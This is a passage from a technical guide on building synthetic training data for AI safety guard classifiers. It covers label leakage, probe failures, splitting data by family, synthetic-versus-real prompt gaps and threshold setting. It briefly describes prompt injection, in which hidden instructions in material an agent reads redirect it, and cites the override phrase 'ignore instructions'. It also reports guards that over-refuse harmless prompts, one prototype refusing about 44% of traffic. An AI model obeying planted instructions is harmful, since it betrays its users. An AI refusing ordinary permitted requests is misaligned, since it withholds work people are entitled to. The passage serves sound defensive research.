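If one of these models wrote the harmful instructions in a dataset and another wrote the benign ones, a classifier might label nearly all of them correctly just by recognising which model wrote each one. The figures probably overstate this risk for short prompts. Sun and colleagues tested replies, which are usually longer than instructions, and accuracy rose with length up to about 256 tokens.

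Having one model rewrite all the data only partly hides which of two generators wrote each item. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased the replies, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the original writer with 91.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising, the only one of the three that removed much of the signal. Controlling length or format in the prompt also did little. For four open models, a 100-word limit lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and a request for plain text lowered it to 91.4%.

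Changing the sampling settings of a single model left almost no trace in its text. A classifier could tell two settings apart at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Different models were easier to tell apart, even within one family. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier picked the right one 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A builder can therefore generate the harmful and benign instructions at different temperatures with little risk of leaking the label, but using different models is riskier.

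#### Templates and giveaway words

Even a single generator can leak the label if it gets different instructions for harmful and benign prompts. Mixtral added the words "safe" and "legal" to its rewrites for Cui and colleagues, which would mark those rewrites as benign in a training set. The closing ban on operational detail in the mirrors of *HaloGuard 1.0* would do the same if it remained in the finished prompts.

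*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes three such cues in data for defending AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The attack examples often contain phrases such as "ignore instructions", which are rare in the benign examples. The attacks also tend to come at the end of the input, where the results of tool calls appear, and often involve security tasks such as checking a user's permissions. An agent trained on this data can miss an attack that lacks these features and refuse harmless work that has them.

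#### Filters that act on one side

Filtering can create a leak in data that had none. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, a second model checks whether each translated harmful prompt keeps its original intent, and rejects translations that soften or summarise the prompt. Benign translations skip this check. In a trial with Amharic, this model rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that other checks and a manual review found to be accurate. If the filter had stayed on, Amharic would have become a strong sign that a prompt was safe. The builders switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

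A judge can also reintroduce a cue that pairing removed. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and the word "steal" appears in both halves of 500 pairs and in neither half of the rest, so the word doesn't predict the label. If the judge wrongly rejects 40% of the benign halves that contain "steal" because of the word, the benign side keeps 300 items with it and 500 without. The word then appears in 37.5% of benign items but still in 50% of harmful ones.

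Deleting the partners of the rejected items would make the two sides equal again, at 300 pairs with the word and 500 without. But it would also leave fewer examples near the boundary, where the data is most useful, so it is better to repair the rejected items if the judge's objection is sound and restore them if it isn't.

### What probes learned from unmatched data

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed that a classifier can score well on unmatched data while relying largely on surface patterns. The paper studied probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input and leave the model unchanged. Other researchers had found that probes separate malicious from benign prompts almost perfectly, and had proposed them as safety detectors.

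The team first repeated this result. They paired a malicious dataset with a benign one, took at most 500 prompts from each, and held back a fifth for testing. The malicious datasets included AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, and the benign ones included Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of general instructions. The probes scored above 98%.

They then tried naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from individual words or short sequences of words and uses no language model. Its accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95. The datasets evidently differ so much in wording that a high score on them is poor evidence that a classifier recognises harm.

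The probes also failed on datasets they had not seen in training. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, with Alpaca as the benign training data.

| Malicious training data | Held-back prompts from the training datasets | Dolly (all benign) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

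The probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions missed 84.8% of AdvBench. With a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, the same training data gave a probe that missed 99.6%. Sentence form may explain much of this, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to treat questions as malicious and commands as benign would do very well in training and label nearly everything in AdvBench benign.

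#### Harmless rewrites

To test the role of form directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. These rewrites should be labeled benign. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, changing the sentence form but keeping the meaning. The probes in this table were trained on Alpaca and AdvBench.

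| Model | Original test prompts | Harmless rewrites in the same form | Harmless rewrites in a new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Llama's probe flagged 79.4% of the harmless rewrites, for an accuracy of 20.6%. Across all combinations of three models, four malicious datasets and two benign ones, accuracy on the rewrites in the same form ranged from 8% to 37%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, so they reacted to individual words as well as to sentence form.

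The failure didn't depend on the details of the probe. A logistic regression and a small neural network also fell to about 23–30% on the rewrites. Probes on the first and middle layers transferred to new data as badly as those on the last layer, and so did probes on models without instruction tuning.

Two features of the rewriting weaken the conclusion somewhat. GPT-4o was told to choose substitutes that look or sound like the original words, and one example it was given changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Some rewrites may therefore confuse a classifier simply because they are odd. An OpenAI model also wrote Alpaca's instructions, so paraphrasing with GPT-4o may have moved the prompts closer to the style of the benign training data as well as away from the form of AdvBench. Still, a drop of nearly 79 points is hard to explain unless the probe relied heavily on wording or form.

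Wang and colleagues also asked the three language models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe. The models classified at least 96.5% of each dataset correctly, which the team takes as evidence that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But surface features separate the labels well in these four datasets, so the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

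Using general instructions as the benign examples gives a classifier many easy ways to tell the labels apart. The harmless rewrites are close to what a matched benign set should contain, because they share the form of the harmful prompts but differ in purpose. Training on them would probably have corrected the probes, but the experiments used them only for testing, after the probes were trained.

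#### When the dataset itself is the cue

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar problem in a much larger collection of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering harmful requests, prompt injections, other attacks and benign text. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones. In those eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also gives the label. A classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time.

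A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and test data. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random benign one. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. On three other models it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The gap remained even when every dataset contained both labels. On five such datasets, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the probe had not been trained on the dataset being tested. Fomin also could not show that particular cues were responsible. Removing 14 features that seemed tied to particular datasets hardly changed the AUC, apparently because other features took their place.

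### Whether fine-tuned classifiers do the same

A probe can only use what the fixed model already represents, whereas fine-tuning changes the model. A fine-tuned guard might therefore learn a better rule from the same data, or it might fit the leaked cue more closely, and the probe experiments can't show which would happen.

Fine-tuned guards can also pick up leaked cues. In the two training sets that Feng and colleagues audited, nearly all refusals are labeled "unharmful", which is consistent with using different writers for safe and unsafe replies. Guards fine-tuned on those sets were sensitive to refusal wording even when the rest of the reply was harmful. Unrelated sentences had much less effect, so the guards were not simply reacting to any change in the text.

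Fomin also tested two fine-tuned prompt-injection detectors. One flagged 82.4% of the benign prompts, and the other flagged only 4.2% of them but missed every harmful request. This is weaker evidence, because neither detector was built to detect ordinary harmful requests and the test didn't isolate a cue.

#### When script became a sign of harm

The clearest case of a leak in a synthetic training set comes from an early version of *HaloGuard 1.0*. The builders found that the guard missed more harmful prompts in other languages than in English, so they added translations of harmful prompts to the training data, but not of benign ones. Nearly all the training prompts in non-Latin scripts were then harmful, so the guard learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm and flagged a Chinese remark about nice weather.

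The fix was to translate each harmful prompt together with its benign counterpart. The translator also has to name the original's tone before translating and then keep that tone, because models tend to turn casual requests into formal prose. If that happened more with harmful prompts than with benign ones, or the reverse, formality would become a new cue to the label.

Language still carries a little information about the label in the released data, now in the opposite direction. Harmful prompts make up 45.4% of the English records and about 28.7% of the others, so language provides roughly 0.02 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.28 bits for "Provide".

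Even with the fix, the smaller guard still raises false alarms on Indic and Southeast Asian prompts. Treating harmful and benign instructions the same way removes only one possible cause of these errors.

### Keeping the two sides alike

The most reliable precaution is to put both halves of a pair through the same steps, starting with one generator and a template that specifies the same length, tone and form for each. If a builder uses several generators, each has to produce items for both labels. Filtering the two sides separately, as in *SingGuard-NSFA*, can upset that balance, so the builder should count the items by generator and label after the last filter.

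The same applies to anything added around a prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* puts the same role-play frames, tables and code blocks around harmful and benign prompts. In its source pool, 210,396 records have a mechanical change of format, 74,419 have an added framing and 25,558 have both. Combining formats with framings also guards against cues that predict the label only when they appear together, provided that each combination is equally common among harmful and benign prompts.

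Repairing a model after training is possible but less dependable. Feng and colleagues switched off at most 8.6% of the internal components of seven guards, which reduced the errors caused by refusal wording at the start of a reply by about 79% on their main test, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. However, they had to know the cue to find the components. Fomin tried seven general methods for making a classifier ignore the source of its data, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions in activation space that identify a dataset. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

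Rebalancing the data also requires a known cue, and it can discard much of the data. In the "Provide" example, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign instructions, only 50 of the benign ones open with the word. Taking equal numbers from all four combinations of cue and label therefore leaves 200 of the 2,000 items. Generating benign instructions that open with "Provide" would usually be better than losing 90% of the data.

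### Testing for label leakage

#### Simple baselines

The easiest test is to train a classifier that is too simple to capture what the request means. A length-only baseline uses only the number of words in each prompt, and a first-word baseline uses only the opening word. On a balanced dataset, both should score close to 50%. With 1,000 independent test items, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a length-only score of 60% is clear evidence of a leak.

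A single length cut-off can miss a small but consistent difference. Suppose prompts range evenly from 5 to 60 words and each benign prompt is two words longer than its harmful partner. The best cut-off would classify only about 52% of prompts correctly, while a program that compared the two prompts in each pair would identify the benign one every time. Comparing within pairs is therefore a good way to detect that a template treats the two sides differently, but it exaggerates how useful length is to a guard that sees one prompt at a time.

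A word-count baseline, such as the naive Bayes method that Wang and colleagues used, is harder to interpret. A score above 50% doesn't prove leakage, because an instruction's purpose usually shows in its words. A classifier that associates "getting away with" with theft and "look out for" with prevention is using a relevant difference. The builder therefore has to read the words that the baseline weights most heavily. If they are "Provide", "legal" and the names of statutes, the data needs work.

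#### Removing a suspected cue

A model doesn't always learn to rely on a cue in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) introduces an automatic test for whether it does. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A program checks which patterns are associated with a label, then checks again on held-out data. Finally, it tests whether the trained classifier tends to mislabel examples that contain a pattern but don't have the label usually associated with it.

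GPT-4o edits each remaining pattern out of a text without changing the text's meaning, and another model verifies the edit. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern. To test "Provide", one could change "Provide a list of" to "List" and see whether the guard becomes less likely to classify the prompt as harmful.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on a standard dataset of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BERT, an older language model fine-tuned on this data, relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and the related model RoBERTa relied on six. On film reviews, the method found patterns in the data but none that the classifier used, so the strength of a cue in the data is only a guide to which tests to run first.

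The same code can then sort the training data into balanced groups for retraining the classifier's final layer. This raised accuracy by up to 12.58 points on a test designed to defeat word-overlap shortcuts. On a dataset of toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava matched the results of an earlier method that needed people to label which demographic groups each comment mentioned. However, the method can only find patterns that the language model proposes and can express in code, so it may miss a generator's overall style.

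#### Swapping generators and sources

A builder can test more easily for reliance on style by training a guard on pairs from one set of models and testing it on pairs from another. If one model wrote the harmful side of the training data and another wrote the benign side, they should swap roles in the test data. A guard that had learned only to recognise the writer, with 97% accuracy, would then score 3%.

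A smaller drop is ambiguous, since the new prompts may be harder. Having people label a sample of both test sets helps distinguish the two explanations. Where the data comes from existing collections, Fomin's method of leaving out one dataset at a time serves a similar purpose. It requires a new training run for each dataset, which takes little compute for a probe but a lot for a large fine-tuned guard.

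#### Harmless rewrites as a test

The rewriting experiment can also test a finished guard. The builder takes harmful test prompts and replaces only the harmful part, so that a question about getting away with shoplifting becomes one about getting away with wearing trainers to the office. Someone should then read the rewrites and remove any that are nonsensical or still harmful. If the guard flags many of the remaining prompts, it is reacting to their form or to the words kept from the originals. Paraphrasing the flagged prompts and testing them again shows whether the form was responsible.

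This test can only detect false alarms. The reverse test adds features that distinguish the benign prompts, such as a longer explanation or a more formal tone, to harmful prompts without changing the request. If the guard then misses more of these prompts, it has learned to associate those features with safety.

### Splitting by family

A pipeline can turn one idea into dozens of records. A request for shoplifting tips may have a benign counterpart, and both may have translations, reworded versions and copies in different formats. If a program assigns each record to training or test at random, related records end up in both sets. When 80% of the records go to training, a test record from a pair has an 80% chance of having its partner there. In a group of five related records, a test record has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one of the other four in training.

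Translations and reworded copies of a test item inflate the score because they have the same label as the item, so a model can answer correctly by memorizing them. The item's partner has the opposite label, so a model that only memorized the partner would often answer wrongly, but it would still have seen the topic and much of the wording.

*HaloGuard 1.0* assigns each family of related examples to a single split, because a search for duplicate text can miss related examples. The two halves of a pair are different strings, and a translation may share no words with its source. A program computes a number from the family and a fixed seed, and that number determines the family's split. Running the program again on the same data gives the same result, so later additions to a family can go into the same split as the original.

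This depends on recording each item's source as the pipeline creates it, because the families are difficult to reconstruct afterwards. It also fails if two nearly identical seeds start separate families, so the builder should remove near-duplicate seeds before assigning splits. A test set of 10,000 records from 500 families may contain little more evidence than 500 independent items, so error margins should be based on the number of families.

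#### Separate templates for the test data

Even unrelated families can resemble one another if the same prompt template produced them. A model may learn the template's patterns and do well on any test item that shares them. *SingGuard-NSFA* reduces this risk by generating its test data with prompt templates and descriptions of risk scenarios that it did not use for training. It also deletes any test item whose wording is nearly identical to that of a training item.

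The test data still shares much with the training data, including the 74 generators, the translation model and the list of risks. The team therefore built another test from 562 examples in five public collections, which other researchers had made by different methods, and expanded it to 3,435 items through translation. All four of the team's models had an F1 of at least 94% on the tests made by the team's own pipeline, but the largest model scored 91.29% on the outside test. The outside test has about twice as many risky items as benign ones, while the others are roughly balanced, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to shared templates and generators.

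## The gap between synthetic prompts and real use

Even without leaked cues, a synthetic dataset can train a model on prompts that hardly anyone sends. Generated prompts tend to be cleaner, longer and more explicit than real ones, and they leave out some of the topics that people ask about. They also contain a far larger share of harmful requests. These three gaps need separate fixes. Making the wording more natural doesn't add missing topics, and neither change determines how confident a guard should be before it blocks a prompt, which depends partly on how common harmful requests are in real use.

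### Wording

"What are some tips for getting away with shoplifting?" is a complete sentence that names the offence. A real user might type "no cameras in the corner shop, worth it?", which never mentions stealing.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared real users' messages from 1,000 ordinary English conversations in WildChat with a model's own versions of them. A judge model rated how much each version resembled a real user's writing. Over 998 usable pairs, the real messages averaged 4.07 and the generated ones 2.94. The real messages scored higher on brevity (by 0.91) and informality (by 0.90), but the largest difference, 1.56, was in the pacing of information. Making generated prompts shorter would therefore close only part of the gap.

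Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, tested whether generated toxic text can replace human text in training models for detoxification. A detoxification model rewrites a toxic sentence in neutral language without changing its meaning. The usual training set, ParaDetox, pairs toxic sentences written by people with neutral versions. The team kept the neutral sentences and had five models write new toxic versions, then did the same with negative reviews from another dataset. They trained the same small model on each set and tested it on ParaDetox's human-written sentences, using a joint score that combines neutrality, preserved meaning and fluency.

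| Source of the toxic training text | Joint score | Distinct insults in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.481 | 390 |
| Models, from neutral ParaDetox sentences | 0.428–0.459 | 293–367 |
| Models, from negative reviews | 0.322–0.362 | 326–386 |

Text generated from neutral sentences lowered the score by 5% to 11%, and text generated from reviews lowered it by 25% to 33%. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the drop to low lexical variety, a familiar result of mode collapse. The most common swear word in the output of one generator, Qwen3-32B, appeared 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human text appeared 6,080 times.

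The paper's figures only partly support this explanation. The sets made from reviews had more distinct insults on average than those made from neutral sentences, but they gave much worse results, largely because adding insults to a negative review often changed its meaning. Among the five sets made from neutral sentences, the one that produced the best model had only 310 distinct insults. The human training text also came from the same collection as the test, which would help regardless of its vocabulary. The experiment is good evidence that generated toxic text can be a poor substitute for human text, but it doesn't establish why, and it tested rewriting rather than refusal.

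### Topics

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, studied harms missing from the training data of a guard that the Chinese company Sangfor runs for its customers. They built test sets mainly from live traffic for three of these harms: misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling. The table gives F1 scores on these sets and on Aegis, a public safety benchmark.

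| Guard | Aegis | Territory | Physical harm | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sangfor's guard, before any update | 86.3 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.5 | 21.2 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 85.7 | 10.6 | 88.8 | 84.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.2 | 0.9 | 66.7 | 28.8 |

The scores in the first row are low partly because the team chose harms that its own guard had let through. The scores on territory also reflect different policies, because a statement that a Chinese company has to block may be acceptable to Meta. Even so, a good score on Aegis didn't predict how these guards would do on a new topic.

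### The share of harmful requests

Let π be the share of prompts that are harmful, R the guard's recall (the share of harmful prompts that it flags) and F its false positive rate. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

For the smaller guard in *HaloGuard 1.0*, R is 90.5% and F is 4.3%.

| Harmful share of prompts | Flags that are right | False alarms per harmful prompt caught |
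|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 18% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 47 |

In the last row, a million prompts would include 1,000 harmful ones. The guard would catch 905 of them and also flag 42,957 benign prompts. Every row uses the same guard and differs only in the mix of prompts.

The 4.3% is an average over benchmarks, and the rate in real use could be higher or lower. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a false positive rate of 22.1% on English prompts from another test, PolyGuardPrompts. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than one in 200 flagged prompts would actually be harmful.

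The rate of harmful requests depends on the harm and the product. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations from five chat services, found toxic content from users in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detector. The rate was about 3% to 4% on Perplexity and 11% to 13% on Grok. Signs of distress and toxic language are not the same as harmful requests, so builders can't use these figures in place of rates measured on their own products.

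To find that figure, people have to label a random sample of prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten, which gives only a rough estimate. Counting the guard's flags instead doesn't work, because nearly all of them are false alarms when harmful prompts are this rare.

#### Choosing the threshold

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and recall stays the same, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct, which is nearly 50 times lower than 4.3%. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, but it also lowers recall.

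A guard's score can mislead in the same way. Suppose a guard learned from equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and its score s is the correct probability of harm for that mix. In use, the odds of harm become

s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π).

When π is 0.001, a prompt that scores 0.99 has only about a 9% chance of being harmful, and a prompt must score 0.999 to have an even chance. This correction assumes that harmful and benign prompts each look the same in use as in training. The gaps in wording and topic make that unlikely, so the builder should set the threshold using real prompts.

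An early prototype by Sharma and colleagues, which put robustness first, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For a later guard against chemical weapons, they expanded the description of permitted content, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within set limits, measured partly on real conversations. On multi-turn WildChat conversations, for example, the false-positive rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than without the guard.

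On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the new chemical weapons guard raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. A guard built with the same improved method for a broader set of weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. The team changed several things at once, and the chemical weapons guard had a narrower job than the prototype, so it's unclear how much of the drop from 44% came from the thresholds.

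Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger one instead of refusing them, so the first stage can have more false positives. Over one month of real traffic, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. If the smaller HaloGuard were the first stage and one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, it would send 4.4% of traffic to the second stage, where harmful prompts would be about 20 times as common as in the traffic overall. But the benign prompts sent on would be harder to classify than average, so the second stage would make more mistakes on them than its ordinary test scores suggest.

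#### How much ordinary data

Training on 999 benign prompts for every harmful one would use a great deal of compute and could teach the guard to let nearly everything through. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a mild form of this problem. When translations were added without limits, safe translated records grew to 65.6% of the data, and recall on harmful English prompts fell. The training data therefore needs a wide range of ordinary prompts, but it shouldn't match the ratio of benign to harmful prompts in real use.

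The data for setting the threshold and testing the guard needs far more benign prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.09%, 1,000 benign prompts would produce about one error, too few to estimate the rate. If a guard makes no errors on n benign prompts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.09% takes about 3,300 prompts with no errors. Estimating a rate of 0.09% with a standard error one fifth as large as the rate takes about 28,000 prompts.

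These prompts have to be a random sample of ordinary use. Benign prompts near a policy boundary are useful for finding faults, but they give a much higher error rate than most users would experience. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its test conversations, which it selects because a model is likely to handle them badly.

### Results on outside data

The largest model in *SingGuard-NSFA* had an F1 of 96.95% on the project's own test, but 91.29% on an outside test that turns published attacks on agents into single requests. Recall fell only slightly, from 98.64% to 97.58%, but precision fell from 95.32% to 85.76%.

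The drop in precision understates how much the false positive rate rose, because the outside test has a larger share of risky items, which on its own would raise precision. The published figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 4% to about 33%.

Guards from other developers had the same trouble, so the model's own data pipeline may not be the cause. The false positive rate of WildGuard, which came out two years earlier, rose from about 1% to 39%. The benign items in the outside test come from the same attack collections as the risky ones, and a panel of models labeled them. Many are probably borderline, and some labels may be wrong. The outside test therefore shows that the guard's precision doesn't carry over to every kind of benign prompt, but it is weak evidence about the effect of synthetic training data.

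ToxicChat comes closer to real use, since its prompts come from people who tried an online demo of the Vicuna chat model. Both guards in *HaloGuard 1.0* score lowest on it out of seven benchmarks, with an F1 of 83.5 for the smaller guard and 84.5 for the larger, but the best competitor reaches only 75.6 on it.

The low score may be due more to the small share of harmful prompts in the test than to real wording. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) used a test portion of ToxicChat in which 362 of 2,853 prompts (12.7%) were harmful. A guard with the smaller HaloGuard's average recall and false positive rate would have an F1 of about 93 on balanced data but only about 82 on this mix. If *HaloGuard 1.0* used a similar mix, its score of 83.5 is about what we would expect from its average error rates. Publishing recall and the false positive rate for each benchmark would show whether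 the mix explains the score.

*CourtGuard* (2026) audited ToxicChat's labels and found that much of the disagreement came from differences in purpose. ToxicChat labels toxicity and attempts to trick the chatbot separately, and merging the two labels counts an attempt as harmful even if the chatbot refused it. Policies also differ on explicit sexual content. Even ToxicChat, with one harmful prompt in eight, has a much higher share of harmful requests than most products would receive.

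### Measuring the gap

To measure the wording gap, a builder can train a classifier to tell synthetic prompts from real ones. Accuracy near 50% on balanced data means the classifier found no usable difference. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) ran such a test on user simulators, which are language models that play users. For each simulator, the researchers trained a linear classifier on embeddings of the behaviour of 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated users. Accuracy ranged from 90.92% to 99.63% across the simulators.

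If a classifier separates simulated from real users with accuracy A on balanced data, the two distributions overlap by at most 2(1 − A). The overlap with real users was therefore at most about 18% for the most realistic simulator and less than 1% for the least realistic.

When training a classifier to tell synthetic safety prompts from real ones, the builder should compare harmful prompts with harmful ones and benign with benign. Otherwise, the classifier can succeed simply because the synthetic set contains more prompts about crime. Matching the prompts by topic as well isolates differences in wording. High accuracy doesn't prove that the gap matters, since the classifier may be relying only on a full stop at the end of generated prompts. It helps to read the prompts it classifies most confidently and to check whether the guard model makes more errors on the real ones.

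Length and vocabulary are easier to compare. The whole spread of lengths matters more than the average, because generators tend to miss very short prompts. For vocabulary, the two samples should have the same number of words, because a larger sample will contain more distinct words anyway. A single measure can mislead. In the data of Pletenev and colleagues, the most common insult made up 42% of all uses of the top five insults in human text, 56% in text from Qwen3-32B and 41% in text from Llama 3 8B. By this measure Llama 3 was no more repetitive than people, but a model trained on its text still performed worse than one trained on human text.

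To look for missing topics, Ming and colleagues compute a novelty score for each conversation x in live traffic. It is the average distance in meaning from x to its ten nearest neighbours in the training data:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))],

where φ gives the embedding of a text and the sum covers the ten neighbours x′. They also score every training item against the rest of the training data and use the 99th percentile as the cut-off. About one conversation in 100 would pass it even if the traffic matched the training data exactly. The system therefore groups the unusual conversations into clusters and alerts people only when a cluster has at least 30 members. They decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise. Embeddings matter here because text on a new topic can look ordinary. A competing method, which retrains only when a prompt looks abnormal, never reacted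 to the two kinds of misinformation.

The most direct way to measure the gap is to test the guard on real prompts that were not used for seeds, anchors, training or thresholds. Prompts collected after the training data was complete are the safest choice. A random sample works well for measuring false positives but badly for recall. In the example with one harmful prompt in 1,000, the guard would miss 95 harmful prompts among the roughly 956,000 it let through, so a person would have to read about 10,000 of those to find one. Builders therefore have to estimate recall mostly from harmful prompts they already know about, such as those customers report, which leaves out harms nobody has noticed.

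### Closing the gap

#### Anchors, length and voice

The generator in *HaloGuard 1.0* imitates existing prompts, called anchors, which a program finds by keyword after removing placeholders and low-quality text. Most of the anchors are not everyday prompts. ToxicChat and a selection from WildChat about violence are the only sources that clearly consist of real conversations, and they contribute about 10,700 of the roughly 161,000 external records. WildGuard's data, the largest source, also includes some real prompts. Drawing evenly from the sources gives the small ones more weight, but a generator that imitates benchmark prompts will still reproduce their style. *HaloGuard 1.0* does not compare its guard with one trained without anchors, so it is unknown how much the anchors help.

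Length targets take very little work to add, since the builder only has to draw each one from the lengths of real prompts. They can't make a prompt less explicit, however, and cutting a benign prompt too short can remove the purpose that made it benign.

*HaloGuard 1.0* goes further and passes some of its records through another model that makes them sound more human. Each rewritten record needs an extra model call and another label check. The rewrite may also just add the second model's habits to the first's, since the classifiers of Sun and colleagues could still usually identify which model wrote a text after it was paraphrased.

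#### Real prompts in the training data

Adding real prompts is the surest way to get real wording, but finding harmful ones takes a lot of reading. At a rate of one harmful prompt in 1,000, people would have to read about a million random prompts to collect 1,000 harmful ones. If they read only the prompts that the guard flags, they would read about 48 for each harmful one, but the collection would lack the harmful prompts that the guard misses.

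Real benign prompts are plentiful, but if all the harmful prompts were generated and all the benign ones were real, a guard could learn to label prompts by whether they were synthetic. It would then pass all real requests, including harmful ones. The training data therefore needs to keep the generated benign counterparts and include some real harmful prompts. Where real harmful prompts are scarce, most of the real benign ones are better used for setting thresholds and testing.

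#### Regenerating as use changes

Sangfor's system generates new data whenever people confirm that a topic is missing. Several models use a description and at least 30 real examples to write roughly 4,000 items. Half are harmful, and half are benign items on the same topic, such as advice against gambling. The system then filters the items and retrains the guard from its base model on all the data collected so far, so that the guard doesn't forget earlier topics.

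For gambling, recall rose from 42.6% to 98.9% and the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. A typical round takes about 16 hours, including two hours of human work, or 24 hours with an extra training stage. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, which included new topics and new ways of disguising requests. It failed on the other, which was in a language its generators wrote badly.

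The test sets and the examples behind the new data come from the same customers' traffic. The scores therefore show that the guard learned the topic as those customers raise it, but they don't show how long the repair will last or how well it would work elsewhere. Frequent retraining also requires a fixed set of older tests to detect any loss in performance. Sangfor's guard maintained its performance on most of its six general benchmarks, and its Aegis score rose from 86.3 to 88.5 over six rounds.

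### Privacy and contaminated benchmarks

Real prompts can contain names, medical details and company secrets. A model trained on these prompts may repeat them, as may a generator that copies too much from an anchor. Builders can reduce the risk by removing personal details before anyone uses the prompts and by rejecting generated text that shares long phrases with its anchor. They can also collect only statistics from live traffic, such as the distribution of prompt lengths, and generate prompts to match.

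Sharma and colleagues kept production data out of their pool of benign training examples and obtained prompts from outside contractors. This protects users, but contractors may not write as they would when they need an answer. The team's test on Claude.ai traffic was therefore important, and it needed only 5,000 conversations.

Public datasets avoid some of these problems, but using them as anchors can make them less useful as tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* takes anchors from the training portions of ToxicChat, WildGuard and both versions of Aegis, and reports scores on the test portions of all four. This is legitimate because the test prompts stay out of training, but the scores measure performance on familiar styles of prompt. The guards' largest leads over competitors are on the ToxicChat and WildGuard tests, which fits that concern, although they trail the best competitor on the first version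 of Aegis.

XSTest is a clearer case, because all of its prompts are meant for testing. The list of anchor sources includes 9,928 safe and 11,035 unsafe XSTest records. That is roughly 40 for each safe prompt in XSTest and 55 for each unsafe one, so most are presumably variants. *HaloGuard 1.0* does not include XSTest among its seven benchmarks, and a good score on it would be weak evidence that this guard avoids over-refusal.

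*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) suggests a way to measure overlap between a benchmark and the training data. A program finds the most similar training item for each benchmark item. It then reports the share of benchmark items whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. The measure should compare meanings so that it catches paraphrased anchors. The builder should run the check on both the anchors and the finished dataset, and keep at least one set of real prompts away from the generator.

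## Checking the quality of the data

Even a good generator produces some broken text, some refusals and some "benign" instructions that are still harmful. If 2% of 100,000 items are bad, that makes 2,000, too many to find by casual reading. Builders therefore check the data in stages, first with simple programs, then with strong models and people for the items that remain. *StepGuard* (2026) builds training data for a guard on AI agents. A program checks the format of each group of contrasting examples, then a model scores the group's content on six points. Only 1,630 of 5,250 groups (31.0%) passed.

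For paired safety data, a sensible order is:

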